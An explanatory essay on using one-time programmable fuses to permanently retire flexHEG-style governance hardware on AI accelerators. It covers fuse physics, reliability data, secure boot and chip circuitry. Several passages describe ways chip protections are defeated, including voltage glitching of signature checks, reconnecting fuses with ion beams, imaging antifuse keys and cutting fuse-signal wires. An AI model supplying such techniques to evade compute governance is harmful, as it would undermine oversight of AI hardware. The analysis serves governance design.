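# One-time programmable fuses as a permanent off-switch for governance hardware on AI chips

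## What would a fuse have to do to retire a governance mechanism on an AI chip?

A one-time programmable fuse is a microscopic piece of on-chip memory whose state can be changed only once. Most modern processors contain some, which manufacturers use to record serial numbers and cryptographic keys and to disable test features before a chip leaves the factory. On an AI chip, a fuse could in principle also permanently end an outside party's control over the chip while leaving the chip running.

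That job only makes sense if somebody has such control, and so far the strongest forms of it exist only as proposals. AI accelerators are the specialised chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, on which companies train and run large AI models. Frontier developers need a great many of them and only a few firms can make them, so a regulator who cannot see inside an AI laboratory might still be able to control its hardware. Within one country, a cloud provider could check how its customers use the chips. Rival states may have no company or inspector that both would trust with that much access. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes hardware to fill this gap.

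### The flexHEG proposal

They propose the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a small trusted computer, sealed in with the accelerator, that checks what the accelerator does and can stop it from breaking agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the political case for the idea and traces it to David Dalrymple, one of the paper's co-authors. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned both documents.

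The small computer is the guarantee processor. Ideally it is an open-source, general-purpose chip that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and sees the data and instructions passing in either direction. It can sign certificates about this traffic. For instance, a developer could prove that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without revealing the actual figure or anything else about the model. Enforcement is optional, but with the right firmware the guarantee processor could also block training jobs above a size limit, require an unexpired licence, or stop a chip that cannot show it is near a trusted location. Petrie and Aarne consider several places to put it: a block on the accelerator's own die, a separate chiplet beside it, a plug-in card, or a replacement for the network card, where all traffic to other machines would have to pass through it.

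The secure enclosure is a housing that protects the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering. It might surround one chip, a server tray or a whole rack. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts immediately. A tamper-responsive enclosure might measure the capacitance of a serpentine conductor in its walls, which a drill or probe would disturb. It might also have sensors for lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes, and a battery to keep all the sensors running when the power is off. Small security processors from IBM and Private Machines already use enclosures of this kind, and nobody has publicly broken the current models. Petrie and Aarne still think a nation-state could probably get through the best of today's enclosures, at a cost per device that they find hard to estimate.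 The housing and the rule-enforcing hardware inside it can together be called the governance enclosure.

The design is called "flexible" because authorised parties can replace its rules by sending new firmware. It leaves open who those parties are, and they could range from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. To keep every device current, the guarantee processor could require an update at a regular interval, such as every three months, and block the accelerator if none arrives. Authorised parties could also shorten or lengthen the interval.

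In April 2025 the existing prototype was modest and worked from high-resolution measurements of power use. Petrie and Aarne estimated that flexHEG hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other accelerators from frontier AI work, counted from when a manufacturer starts work on it. Engineers would therefore have to settle the details of any off-switch years before anyone wanted to use it.

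### Secure boot and one-time programmable memory

Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device. Under secure boot, a chip runs only firmware that carries a valid signature from an accepted key. When the power comes on, a short program fixed in the silicon reads the firmware, checks its signature against a public key, and either hands over control or stops. Only the matching private key can produce a valid signature, so whoever holds that key, usually the manufacturer, decides what the chip may run. Many devices add rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a stored value and rejects older versions, so that nobody can reinstall a signed release with a known vulnerability. Secure boot can be attacked physically. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common attack is to swap in different firmware and disturb the chip's supply voltage at the exact moment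 of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. On a governed accelerator, secure boot keeps the owner from replacing the rules on the guarantee processor. It also gives the manufacturer a continuing power over the accelerator that does not depend on the enclosure.

Secure boot depends on a few values that nobody may change, such as which key is accepted. One-time programmable (OTP) memory suits them because each bit can change only once and in one direction. OTP bits come in two common forms: an eFuse starts as a conducting link and a current raises its resistance, while an antifuse starts as an insulator and a high voltage makes it conduct. Changing either one is called "burning" it. Most OTP bits only store a 0 or 1, so burning one doesn't cut power to part of the chip the way blowing a household fuse cuts power to a circuit. It has an effect only if another circuit or some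 firmware reads the bit and is designed to act on it.

### Why rules that can change call for an exit that cannot

Petrie and Aarne want updates to take effect only when enough of the pre-specified parties approve, and they allow updates to change the conditions for accepting later ones. This is sensible because AI changes so fast, but it also means that the people who can sign new firmware can override any expiry date set in the existing firmware.

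Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the size of training runs until 2035, and the guarantee processors store that date. In 2034 a quorum signs an update that changes 2035 to 2045. An owner who declines to install it loses use of the accelerator when the update interval runs out. An owner who opens the enclosure to get at the guarantee processor sets off the tamper response. Even if the quorum keeps its word and lifts the cap on time, the guarantee processor still accepts signed updates, so a later set of governments could bring the cap back. Even without bad faith, the treaty body could fall apart, leaving nobody to sign updates, and chips that need one every three months would stop working.

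The quorum could sign a final software update that lifts every restriction and refuses all later updates, since updates may rewrite the rules for accepting updates. This would be useful, but it would last only as long as the firmware that contains it. Anyone who can replace that firmware, through the manufacturer's signing key or a flaw in secure boot, can undo the update. A fuse is attractive because its state does not depend on a signature.

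The purpose of the flexHEG design provides a serious argument against a retirement fuse. Petrie and Aarne want a state to be able to make credible promises about what its accelerators will do in future. Such a promise is credible only if the state cannot later disable the guarantee system, so they want defences even against an adversary who attacks the enclosure openly and does not mind being caught. A retirement fuse is a built-in way to disable that system. If the wrong party can burn it early, every promise that rests on the enclosure is only as reliable as the protection around the fuse. Providing an exit can therefore weaken the state's commitment, and the risk depends largely on who can authorise the burn.

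The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, raises a milder version of these questions. It would make the Commerce Department require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some means of detecting diversion to embargoed countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported putting a group of chip bills into the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which relayed a Politico report. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported a day later that Scott's approval was the last one needed, that the group included the Chip Security Act, and that the defence package could appear within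 days. The negotiated wording may differ from earlier versions, but the text in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the Michigan congressman offered for the House defence bill in June, has no expiry date and no provision for removing or retiring a mechanism. The Secretary of Commerce may waive the requirements on grounds of competitiveness and national security, but a waiver would not alter a chip already in a foreign data centre. The mechanisms are light: site audits, attestations by a reliable company, or a location check that exchanges signals with a trusted server. The text does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, or location checks that need new hardware. It does permit a rule requiring that attempts to disable a mechanism be reported to the Commerce Department as tampering, and without an exception that rule might well cover an owner who burned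 a retirement fuse.

### Destroying the accelerator or releasing it

One-time fuses do appear in the flexHEG design, with the opposite purpose. If the sensors detect a breach, the enclosure has to erase its secret keys before an attacker can read them. Where the aim is also to protect promises about future use, Petrie and Aarne want the breach to disable the accelerator for good, since otherwise an attacker could give up the keys, throw away the guarantee processor and keep a working chip. They list three ways to do it:

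- Large capacitors charge up during normal operation and, on a breach, discharge into critical parts of the chip at a voltage that wrecks them. This needs only fairly simple extra circuitry and no change to the accelerator's die, so it suits chips that already exist.
- Thousands or millions of antifuse bits sit throughout the accelerator, which works only while they hold a particular pattern. On a breach the tamper circuit burns them en masse. Petrie and Aarne rate this as highly effective, but engineers have to build it in from the start of the chip's design.
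- Nanothermite, a material that reacts very fast and gives off intense heat, sits on the surface of the chip until a small electrical pulse ignites it. They call this option more experimental.

A retirement fuse would have to burn into a pattern that lets the accelerator work normally while the governance enclosure no longer controls it. The antifuse scheme does the opposite, since its tamper response burns a pattern with which the accelerator cannot work. Destruction is much easier to engineer because a chip can fail in countless ways and any of them will do, so the designer can scatter a million bits without worrying much about which ones burn properly. Retirement has only one acceptable outcome, and a partial burn might leave the chip partly governed or dead.

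Retiring the mechanism would also require disarming its tamper response. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuit self-contained and separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can sabotage the chip by triggering the circuit remotely. But a fuse that shut down only the guarantee processor would leave the tamper circuit armed, and an owner who opened a "retired" unit to fix a cooling leak could destroy the accelerator. Retirement would therefore need some connection to the tamper circuit that an attacker could not also use to disarm it.

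### Three tests for retirement

Retiring the governance enclosure means permanently ending its control over the accelerator while the accelerator keeps working. To do this, a fuse must meet three requirements.

The burn would have to be irreversible, so that no owner, manufacturer or government could restore the bit to its old state or make the chip misread a burned bit as unburned. Voltage glitches can defeat signature checks, which suggests that the way a chip reads a fuse may be easier to attack than the fuse itself.

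The fuse would have to leave no residual control path, that is, no route by which an outside party could still restrict or direct the chip after retirement. The guarantee processor is the obvious path, but Petrie and Aarne also describe one that needs no enclosure. Modified firmware on existing accelerators would let the chip keep operating only with occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. A manufacturer that kept its signing key could impose this firmware on a chip even after its guarantee processor had been disabled.

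After the fuse retires the mechanism, the chip must still start, reach its memory and network, and do useful computation at roughly its former speed. Engineers call making a chip permanently unusable "bricking" it.

A method can fairly easily pass two of these tests and fail the third. Nanothermite is irreversible and leaves nobody in control, but it destroys the accelerator. A fuse that only stops the guarantee processor from checking rules might be permanent and harmless to the chip, yet still let the manufacturer use its key to control which firmware the accelerator may load.

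No known AI chip has a retirement fuse, so the evidence on whether one could meet the requirements has to come from open chip designs, published proposals and other hardware. That hardware is mainly game consoles, phones and microcontrollers, whose makers have burned fuses for years to take abilities away from the devices' owners.

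## Can a blown fuse be undone?

A retirement fuse has to stay burned for as long as anyone uses the chip. Years of heat and current might gradually reconnect the material, or someone with laboratory equipment might repair the connection. A properly burned fuse seems to resist both quite well, though much of the long-term evidence comes from older fuse designs than an AI accelerator would use. The wiring around the fuse is easier to attack than the fuse itself.

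### How an eFuse burns

Chipmakers used to store permanent bits by cutting small metal links with a laser. The laser has to reach the bare surface of the chip, so this only works before packaging. A retirement fuse might have to burn years later, in a data centre. An eFuse burns electrically, so it can be burned at any time. *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002) describes a version from IBM and Infineon that needed no extra manufacturing steps.

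Their fuse is a strip of polysilicon, which chips of the period used for transistor gates, with a thin layer of cobalt silicide on top. The silicide, a compound of metal and silicon, carries most of the current while the fuse is cold. A narrow link, which worked best at 1.2 micrometres long, joins the strip's two wider ends: the cathode, where electrons enter, and the anode, where they leave.

To burn the fuse, a transistor switches on for 200 microseconds and lets through a current that peaks at about 10 milliamps. A small indicator LED uses about as much, but the fuse link is so thin that it reaches an estimated 850°C. A household fuse would break and cut off its own current, but the eFuse keeps conducting because its polysilicon conducts far better when hot and takes over from the silicide. Kothandaraman and colleagues measured a steady 360 ohms for the last 150 microseconds of the pulse,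 so the current has time to move the metal.

It does so by electromigration, in which flowing electrons push metal atoms along with them. Chip designers normally try to prevent this, since it eventually breaks wires. The flow of atoms through a given area is

J = N · D · q · E / (k · T)

where N is the density of atoms, D is how readily they diffuse, q is their effective charge, E is the local electric field, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. An even flow would not cut anything, because a new atom would arrive for each one that left. A gap opens only where more atoms leave than arrive, so J has to change along the link. D rises steeply with temperature, which means that a sharp temperature difference will do the job. The engineers therefore made the cathode much larger than the link. The cathode stays relatively cool and supplies few atoms, while the hot link beside it loses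 many. Cobalt piles up towards the anode, and X-ray analysis showed practically none left in the bare patch near the cathode.

The engineers measured 512 fuses before and after burning them. Resistance rose from about 120 ohms to a few megohms, an increase of more than ten thousand times. This difference makes it easy for a circuit to sense whether a fuse is burned, which means measuring its resistance and converting it to a 0 or a 1.

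Reversing the current moved the bare patch to the other end of the link. This was good evidence for electromigration, but it also raises the possibility that a reverse current could push the cobalt back in a burned fuse. According to the paper, a burned fuse passes too little current during sensing for this to happen. At 3.3 volts, the supply voltage in the experiment, a 3-megohm link would pass about one microamp. That is roughly a ten-thousandth of the burning current, and the heating falls by about the same factor. This argument covers ordinary use, but not a deliberate attempt to reverse the fuse with a much higher voltage.

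For this device, the engineers preferred a gentler burn to a more violent one. When they raised the voltage on the transistor's gate above 1.5 volts, the link ruptured within 1 to 5 microseconds, usually in the middle. They rejected rupture for storing bits because links broken by heat behaved inconsistently and were unstable when repeatedly heated and cooled. An AI accelerator heats up and cools down whenever large jobs start and stop, so this sort of instability would matter for a retirement fuse.

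Other eFuses end up in a different physical state. In *Blowing of Polysilicon Fuses*, Lee, Fowler and colleagues (2010) worked with engineers from the chipmaker Analog Devices to study fuses made of polysilicon and tungsten silicide. These fuses melt, along with some of the glass around them. In their model, molten glass squeezes into the link near one end until it almost closes off the conductor. The link then ruptures because silicon contracts when it melts. Their micrograph of a burned fuse shows both a void and a layer of glass in the gap. A stray current seems unlikely to remove the glass and put a conductor back in its place.

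Fuses also became quicker to burn. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes an IBM array of about four thousand bits, built on a 65-nanometre process, in which burning a fuse took 20 microseconds at 1.5 volts. But advanced chips would soon stop using polysilicon fuses. Around 2009, Intel's 32-nanometre processors had metal transistor gates, which left no polysilicon gate layer to make fuses from. Gibb (2015) reports in *A Look at Metal eFuses* that Intel used metal eFuses in these processors, and examines another metal design from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI accelerators.

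A current accelerator would therefore probably contain metal eFuses or antifuses, so the resistances from 2002 don't indicate its margins. The mechanism may also differ. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025) write in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* that a simple metal fuse melts and ruptures much as a household fuse does. Although rupture made for poor silicide fuses, it may not make for poor metal ones. A designer would need the foundry's data on how its fuses age.

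### How an antifuse burns

In modern chips, the insulator that an antifuse breaks down is usually the layer between a transistor's gate and the silicon channel below. Most chips already have this layer in two thicknesses, thin for the fast transistors in the core and thick for the transistors that handle higher voltages at the edge of the chip.

The RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, has antifuse memory designed by Synopsys that uses two thicknesses of insulator in a single transistor. The thick insulator covers most of the channel, and the thin insulator covers the far end, where an ordinary transistor would have its second terminal. To burn a bit, the chip generates a high voltage, applies it to the gate and connects the channel to ground. Antifuses generally need about 6 to 10.5 volts. The voltage must be high enough to break the thin insulator reliably but low enough to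 leave the thick one intact.

To read a bit, the chip applies a lower voltage to the gate than it uses for programming and checks an output line that it holds weakly at zero. If the thin insulator is intact, the line stays at zero and the bit reads as 0. If the insulator has broken down, current flows from the gate through the damaged spot and along the channel, which pulls the line up, and the bit reads as 1.

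The insulating layer in advanced chips was already only about one nanometre, or a few atoms, thick more than twenty years ago, so the damage from burning a fuse is too small to see with a scanning electron microscope. Undoing the burn would mean restoring that layer underneath a gate on a finished chip. Someone might be able to reroute a circuit around the fuse cell, but repairing the cell itself looks far less practical.

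Zonenberg and colleagues at the security company IOActive accidentally found some further support for this. They tried a type of ion milling that left an excellent surface finish but burned every antifuse in the array. Rough handling pushed the bits towards the burned state, which is reassuring about permanence but less so about the risk of a retirement fuse burning too early.

### Do burned bits drift back?

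Some blown fuses have reconnected on their own. Some programmable memories of the 1970s stored bits in links of nichrome, a nickel–chromium alloy, and engineers found that a burned link could slowly grow back and conduct again. This mostly happened to links that had burned badly, leaving only a narrow gap. A good burn left a wide gap. A photograph in the IOActive paper shows a nichrome fuse of that period with a gap about 700 nanometres wide.

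A much better documented episode involved antifuses in spacecraft electronics. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that the customer wires internally after buying it. In the RTSX-S and SX-A families from the American company Actel, antifuses sat between metal wires, with amorphous silicon as the insulator, and the customer burned the ones where wires should join. According to *Evaluation of Actel FPGA Products by JAXA* (Sakaide, Nemoto and colleagues, 2005), American users had been reporting failures of burned antifuses since 2003, and the cause was still unclear two years later. Many users were worried because they had launches approaching.

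The fullest account is *PPBI for OTP FPGAs* (Hernan, 2014), from a European Space Agency working group. While the chip was running, the resistance of a single burned antifuse would suddenly rise by a factor of ten to a thousand. This delayed the signal passing through it, and the timing error made the circuit fail. Ordinary factory tests could miss this fault.

The Mars Exploration Rover programme lost 16 of about 75 chips in screening, and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter programme rejected 3 of 6. The early conclusion, from a meeting at NASA's Goddard centre in January 2004, was that the testing had probably caused the rover failures. The test equipment had exceeded voltage limits and the staff did not fully understand it, while three of the 16 chips had failed to program. That December, *A Comparison of Radiation-Hard and Radiation-Tolerant FPGAs for Space Applications* (Roosta, 2004) still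 listed power transients as a possible cause, alongside faulty programming methods and manufacturing variations.

A joint team from NASA, the Aerospace Corporation and several contractors then ran chips well within Actel's specification, at about 40°C and a normal voltage. More than 6% of one model, the RT54SX32S, failed. Hernan doesn't say how many were tested, so the precision of this rate is hard to judge, but bad test equipment could no longer explain all the failures.

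The working group blames a manufacturing fault that became harmful during the burn. The plant in Japan that made these chips had left traces of polymer under the small tungsten plugs that connect to the antifuses. The burn heated the polymer to about 1,000°C and turned some of it into gas. The pressure pushed the half-formed link sideways, away from the tungsten and into the surrounding oxide, where it finally formed poorly. Actel changed its programming software twice, and independent tests of the first revision gave inconsistent results. It also moved production to UMC, a foundry in Taiwan, which used a different antifuse structure. Hernan reports that one kind of antifuse on the early UMC chips failed at a very low rate, and that lower stress and better programming eliminated these failures.

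The later tests were much larger than the ones that had found the problem:

| Chips | Extent of the test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actel parts for the Mars Exploration Rovers | About 75 chips | 16 failed, from several causes | Hernan |
| Actel parts for the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter | 6 chips | 3 rejected | Hernan |
| RT54SX32S, original antifuse | Mild conditions, within specification | Over 6% failed | Hernan |
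| RTSX-SU, redesigned antifuse | Over 1.5 million device-hours by late 2004 | No failures | Roosta |
| RTAX250S and RTAX2000S, later generation | 164 chips, 984,000 device-hours | No antifuse failures | Hernan |

*Lifetest of Actel AX2000 Field Programmable Gate Array* (Crain, Scarpulla and Graziano, 2013) reports the largest test, in which the Aerospace Corporation ran 760 later-generation chips between 2007 and 2012. Some were held at 85°C and some at −40°C, and the rest were cycled between roughly those temperatures every few hours. After nearly 26.5 million device-hours, no antifuse had failed.

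A test without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. Crain and colleagues estimated that limit, with 60% confidence, at about 26 failures per billion hours for an average chip with 185,000 antifuses carrying signals. If every antifuse has the same risk, the chance that any given one fails within ten years is at most about 1 in 80 million. If a million accelerators had one such antifuse each, most likely none of those antifuses would fail in that time.

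That figure does not necessarily apply to an AI chip, because the Actel antifuses joined two metal wires, whereas a modern OTP memory generally breaks down a transistor's gate insulator. Crain and colleagues tested so many chips because nobody understood the failure mechanisms well enough to rely on a shorter test at higher stress. For the newer type, the memory designer Kilopass (2012) announced that its antifuses on a 28-nanometre process with metal gates went through 500 hours of hot operation and 500 hours of hot storage with no failures. Heat speeds up ageing, so three weeks of each represents a longer period at normal temperatures, but this is a vendor's test of its own product and is much shorter than the life of an accelerator.

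A retirement bit, however, can tolerate a larger rise in resistance than an antifuse in an FPGA, which may carry fast signals. There, a tenfold rise can be enough to cause an error. A retirement bit only has to be distinguishable from an unburned one. According to Hernan, an Actel-type antifuse has a resistance on the order of gigohms before burning and under 100 ohms after. A damaged one can have anywhere from a hundred to tens of thousands of ohms, which is still thousands of times less than an unburned one. Hernan points out that a damaged antifuse still works if it only has to hold an input high or low.

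Other fuses can tolerate less drift in resistance. Zonenberg and colleagues cite a silicide eFuse whose resistance rose only about twentyfold when blown, from 150 ohms to somewhat more than 3,000. According to Hernan, the resistance of some amorphous-silicon antifuses has also jumped so much that the circuit might treat them as open. Normal operating voltages could often close them again, but he warns against relying on this because the right voltage might never reach the damaged spot.

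A chip designer could guard against drift by storing the retirement bit in several fuses and taking a majority vote. This works well when bits fail independently, but much less well against a defect like the polymer residue, which could affect every copy on a chip and every chip in a batch. Checking the quality of the burn would help with both kinds of failure. Actel's programming equipment applies extra pulses after a link has formed and measures its resistance several times at different voltages. A retirement circuit could do something similar before reporting that the burn was complete.

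### Reconnecting a burned fuse on purpose

In some datasheets, "fuse" means ordinary rewritable memory behind a lock, which is the easiest kind of fuse to reverse. IOActive (2008) described a secure memory chip from Atmel whose "fuses" were really EEPROM cells. According to the datasheet, they could not be reset once blown, but ultraviolet light reset them. A specification for a retirement fuse would have to require a physical change in the material and include a way for an inspector to confirm it.

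Real fuses have failed too. Smartcard manufacturers add circuitry that gives full access to the chip's internals so that they can test the processor after making it. Once testing is over, they burn a polysilicon fuse to cut off this access. In *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors*, Kömmerling and Kuhn (1999) warned that an attacker could reconnect the fuse with a focused ion beam, which can cut and add microscopic wiring. They wanted manufacturers to destroy the test circuitry altogether, for example by placing it in the strip between neighbouring chips, 80 to 200 micrometres wide, which a saw removes when it cuts up the wafer.

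The attacker in this case adds a conductor that bypasses the burned fuse, without restoring the fuse itself. So even if the burn is irreversible, it doesn't protect the function that the fuse controls. Sawing off the circuitry is stronger because it leaves nothing to reconnect, but it can't be used on an accelerator that has to remain under governance for years and then be released in the field.

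An antifuse requires the opposite edit. A burned antifuse conducts, so an attacker who wanted it to look unburned would have to break a connection or force the output to zero. Cutting a wire may be easier than adding one. The choice between an eFuse and an antifuse therefore matters less against this attack than the number of places where the chip depends on the bit.

The practicality of physically reversing a blown fuse depends heavily on who has the chip. A smartcard attacker owns the card and may need to open only one to get something valuable. After an accelerator's governance hardware is retired, its owner wants it to stay free of control, and the party that might want control back is somewhere else. A government that tried to undo the retirement on 100,000 accelerators would first have to get hold of them, and at one day each on a single instrument, the work would take more than 270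 years. A government that already had the accelerators could just keep them. Physical reversal makes more sense against a handful of machines, or against chips passing through a repair shop or the second-hand market, whose next owner might not know about the change.

### Reading a fuse and changing it

Zonenberg and colleagues showed in 2025 that antifuse memory is easier to read than vendors had claimed. Vendors had sold it as practically impossible to read by physical attack, partly because known methods examined only one bit, or a few neighbouring bits, at a time. A laboratory quoted the researchers just over $3,000 per sample, so reading a 256-bit key would have cost more than half a million dollars. The researchers instead used a focused ion beam to image the RP2350's memory, capturing hundreds of cells in each picture. Burned and unburned cells hold electric charge differently, so they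 appear with different brightness.

Cells in two adjacent rows share a contact, so the image shows whether at least one cell in each pair is burned, but not which. This is enough to recover many keys, because the other cell in each pair is likely to be blank. The researchers read 2,048 pairs, covering 4,096 bits, in about an hour. The attack takes roughly a day of preparation and a few hours on the instrument. It needs only one target chip once the attacker has worked out the layout on blank ones. A focused ion beam system costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or roughly $400 with a trained operator.

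None of this changed any bit from 1 to 0, and the preparation destroys the chip. Another entrant in the same Raspberry Pi competition extracted fuse contents by fault injection, which disturbs the chip while it is running and also leaves the fuses unchanged.

For a retirement fuse, readability is mostly harmless, since whether the chip has retired is no secret. An owner who doubted that the fuses had burned could even sacrifice a few accelerators for a laboratory to inspect, rather than rely on the chips' own firmware. Readability would be a problem if the same memory held a secret that could authorise a burn, especially if many chips shared that secret. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend different keys for each device, or designs that avoid storing valuable secrets on the chip.

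### Editing the circuits of an AI chip

Changing a circuit is harder than reading a memory, because the chip has to work afterwards. The smartcards of 1999 had large features and few layers of wiring. The RP2350 is made on a 40-nanometre process, and the IOActive team did not need to keep it working. Leading AI accelerators use processes that manufacturers label as 5 nanometres or below, with much denser wiring. The chips usually sit face down in their packages, next to stacks of memory, and draw hundreds of watts. Anyone editing the circuit would have to reach the right wire from the back of the chip, alter it without damaging its neighbours, and leave the accelerator able to run at full power.

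Undoing a blown fuse may still be possible. Chip companies use focused ion beams to edit their own advanced prototypes, so that they can test a correction before paying for new manufacturing masks. They have the design files and can spare several samples. A state that obtained the same files, or the manufacturer's help, would start with similar advantages. It is prudent to assume that such a state could edit some individual accelerators, at a cost it could justify for a few valuable machines but not for a whole data centre.

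The fuse memory would not be hard to find, because its regular rows stand out against the irregular logic around it. Zonenberg and colleagues note this about memories in general and suggest hiding sensitive functions among millions of ordinary gates. But someone editing the chip's circuitry might not need to touch the memory at all. The value of a retirement bit has to travel to the circuits that act on it, and if it travels along one wire, cutting that wire could make the accelerator behave as though its fuse had never been blown.

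## How does a blown fuse switch off a function?

A blown fuse disables a function through a chain of circuits. A sensing circuit reads the fuse, a register stores the result, and logic decodes it and sends a signal to whatever the fuse controls.

Chipmakers seldom publish this part of their designs, but OpenTitan's documentation covers the whole path from a fuse to the function it controls. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the small part of a computer that checks firmware and protects keys for the rest. It isn't an AI chip and has no retirement fuse.

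### From a resistance to a signal

A chip normally reads its fuses when it powers on, by comparing each fuse's resistance with a threshold. The fuse memory outputs only a few bits at a time, but the hardware that depends on them needs them all continuously, so the chip copies the important bits into ordinary registers, called shadow registers. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for its fuse controller describes a design that does this once per power cycle.

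While the chip is running, its behaviour depends on the register, not on the fuse, so a newly burned fuse has no effect until the chip restarts. A laser or voltage pulse that flips a bit in the register could bring a disabled function back for a while, even though the fuse is still burned.

OpenTitan has several defences against this. After a reset, the fuse controller outputs a safe default, such as "no access", until it has read the fuses and they have passed its checks. Later, at irregular intervals, it reads the fuses again and compares them with the registers. A mismatch returns every output to its default and raises an alert. At start-up, the controller reads the most sensitive bits, which record the chip's life-cycle stage, three times: first to fill the registers, then in ascending order of address, then in descending order. A single well-timed pulse is unlikely to corrupt all three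 readings in the same way.

Another block, the life-cycle controller, decodes those bits and broadcasts signals that permit or forbid particular functions. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* for this block, each signal has four bits. The pattern 0101 means on, 1010 means off, and any other pattern is invalid, so an attacker would have to flip all four bits to turn "off" into "on". The main processor cannot fetch its first instruction until the signals are stable, so no firmware runs before they take effect.

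The permission signal ends at a gate. For a debug port, the gate passes commands to the processor only while the signal is on.

A retirement fuse could use the same path, but either default would cause a problem. If the default is "governed", a retired accelerator would be governed briefly at every start, and any failed check would bring the rules back. If the default is "retired", someone who wants to escape the rules early only has to make a check fail. OpenTitan can avoid this choice because its safe default is to do nothing, but an accelerator's owner would not accept that default.

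### Hardware gates and firmware checks

With a hardware gate, a fixed circuit connects the fuse to the function, and software can't change it. The function could return only if the chip misread the fuse, the register changed, someone cut or overrode the wire, or another route avoided the gate. Factory test circuits could provide such a route, because they can load values straight into a chip's registers and so imitate a state that the fuses don't hold. OpenTitan turns these circuits off in chips that are in normal use.

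Often, though, the fuse only supplies a value that firmware reads before deciding what to do. This is cheaper, and a manufacturer can add such a check after the chip is finished, but it can fail in many more ways. Even if the fuse and its register work correctly, someone could replace the firmware, reinstall a version that predates the check, exploit a bug, or use fault injection to make the processor skip the deciding instruction.

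Putting the check in read-only memory prevents anyone from replacing it, but also prevents the manufacturer from fixing it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-11835* describes a flaw in the read-only code of Caliptra, an open-source security block for data-centre chips. During one type of update, the code verified new firmware in a memory location supplied by another processor, without checking that the location was the approved one. An attacker who had already compromised that processor could alter the firmware after Caliptra verified it and before Caliptra loaded it. Caliptra's reports would still contain the fingerprint of the original version. The flaw involved secure boot, not a fuse, but a firmware check on a retirement bit could go wrong in the same way.

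### Intel's AVX-512, hidden and then fused off

Intel's Alder Lake processors are a rare case in which a company tried to disable the same function first in firmware and then with a fuse. The function was AVX-512, a set of instructions that process 512 bits at a time. Alder Lake's larger "performance" cores had the circuits for it, but its smaller "efficiency" cores did not, and a program that used AVX-512 on an efficiency core could crash. Intel decided to drop the feature and told reporters that every Alder Lake chip would have it fused off.

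Cutress and Frumusanu (2021) tested this in *The Intel 12th Gen Core i9-12900K Review*. One motherboard showed no sign of AVX-512, but another, from ASUS, had an option for it in the start-up menu. They switched off the efficiency cores, enabled the option, and got essentially the full set of instructions that Intel was planning for its next server chips. Intel had apparently only hidden the setting in the firmware it supplies to motherboard makers, and several of them had found it.

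Intel then tried new microcode, the low-level code that a processor loads at start-up. Klotz's *Intel BIOS Updates Officially Disable Alder Lake's AVX-512 Capabilities* relays tests in which AVX-512 disappeared after a motherboard update, although the menu option remained. Owners who kept the old motherboard firmware kept the feature. MSI, another motherboard maker, soon released test firmware that let users choose the microcode, and AVX-512 worked again, according to Tom's Hardware's *MSI Re-Enables AVX-512 Support on Alder Lake CPUs*.

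In early March 2022, Intel told the press that it would fuse off AVX-512 in future chips, according to TechPowerUp's *Intel is Now Fusing Off AVX-512 support in Alder Lake CPUs* (2022). Intel's support page *Is AVX-512 Fused Off on Alder Lake Client Products?*, last reviewed that month, confirms the plan and says that some early desktop chips shipped without the fuse blown. PC Gamer's *Intel kills Alder Lake AVX-512 support for good* predicted that this would end the workarounds, except for people with an early chip and old firmware.

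A processor can permanently lose a large block of circuitry and still work normally, which is encouraging for retiring governance hardware. But Intel blew these fuses in the factory and could not blow them in chips it had already sold. An accelerator would therefore need both its retirement fuse and the circuit for blowing it built in before it left the factory.

The case also shows why an owner shouldn't rely on a manufacturer's word that something is fused off. Reviewers could disprove Intel's claim quickly by running an AVX-512 instruction. A leftover control mechanism is much harder to find by testing, since it may do nothing until somebody sends the right signed message.

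### Keys that exist only in one fuse state

A function can also depend on a fuse through a cryptographic key. OpenTitan derives its keys partly from the chip's life-cycle state. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists one value for chips in normal use and another for chips returned to the manufacturer for fault-finding. When a chip moves between these states, its keys change and it can no longer decrypt what it encrypted before.

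An attacker can't get around this by skipping an instruction, because there is no yes-or-no decision to skip. To recover the function, the attacker would need to copy the old key or make the hardware calculate it with the old state value. The protection therefore depends on keeping the key secret, and a manufacturer that kept a copy of the chip's root key could repeat the calculation elsewhere.

A more drastic option is to destroy the source of the key. *Self-Destructing Circuits and More Security Schemes* (Moore, 2024) describes a circuit that does this, which a team from the University of Vermont and the chip company Marvell presented in February 2024. Eric Hunt-Schroeder, a doctoral student at Vermont and a manager at Marvell, was motivated by reports that researchers had used an electron microscope to clone a chip's supposedly unique key.

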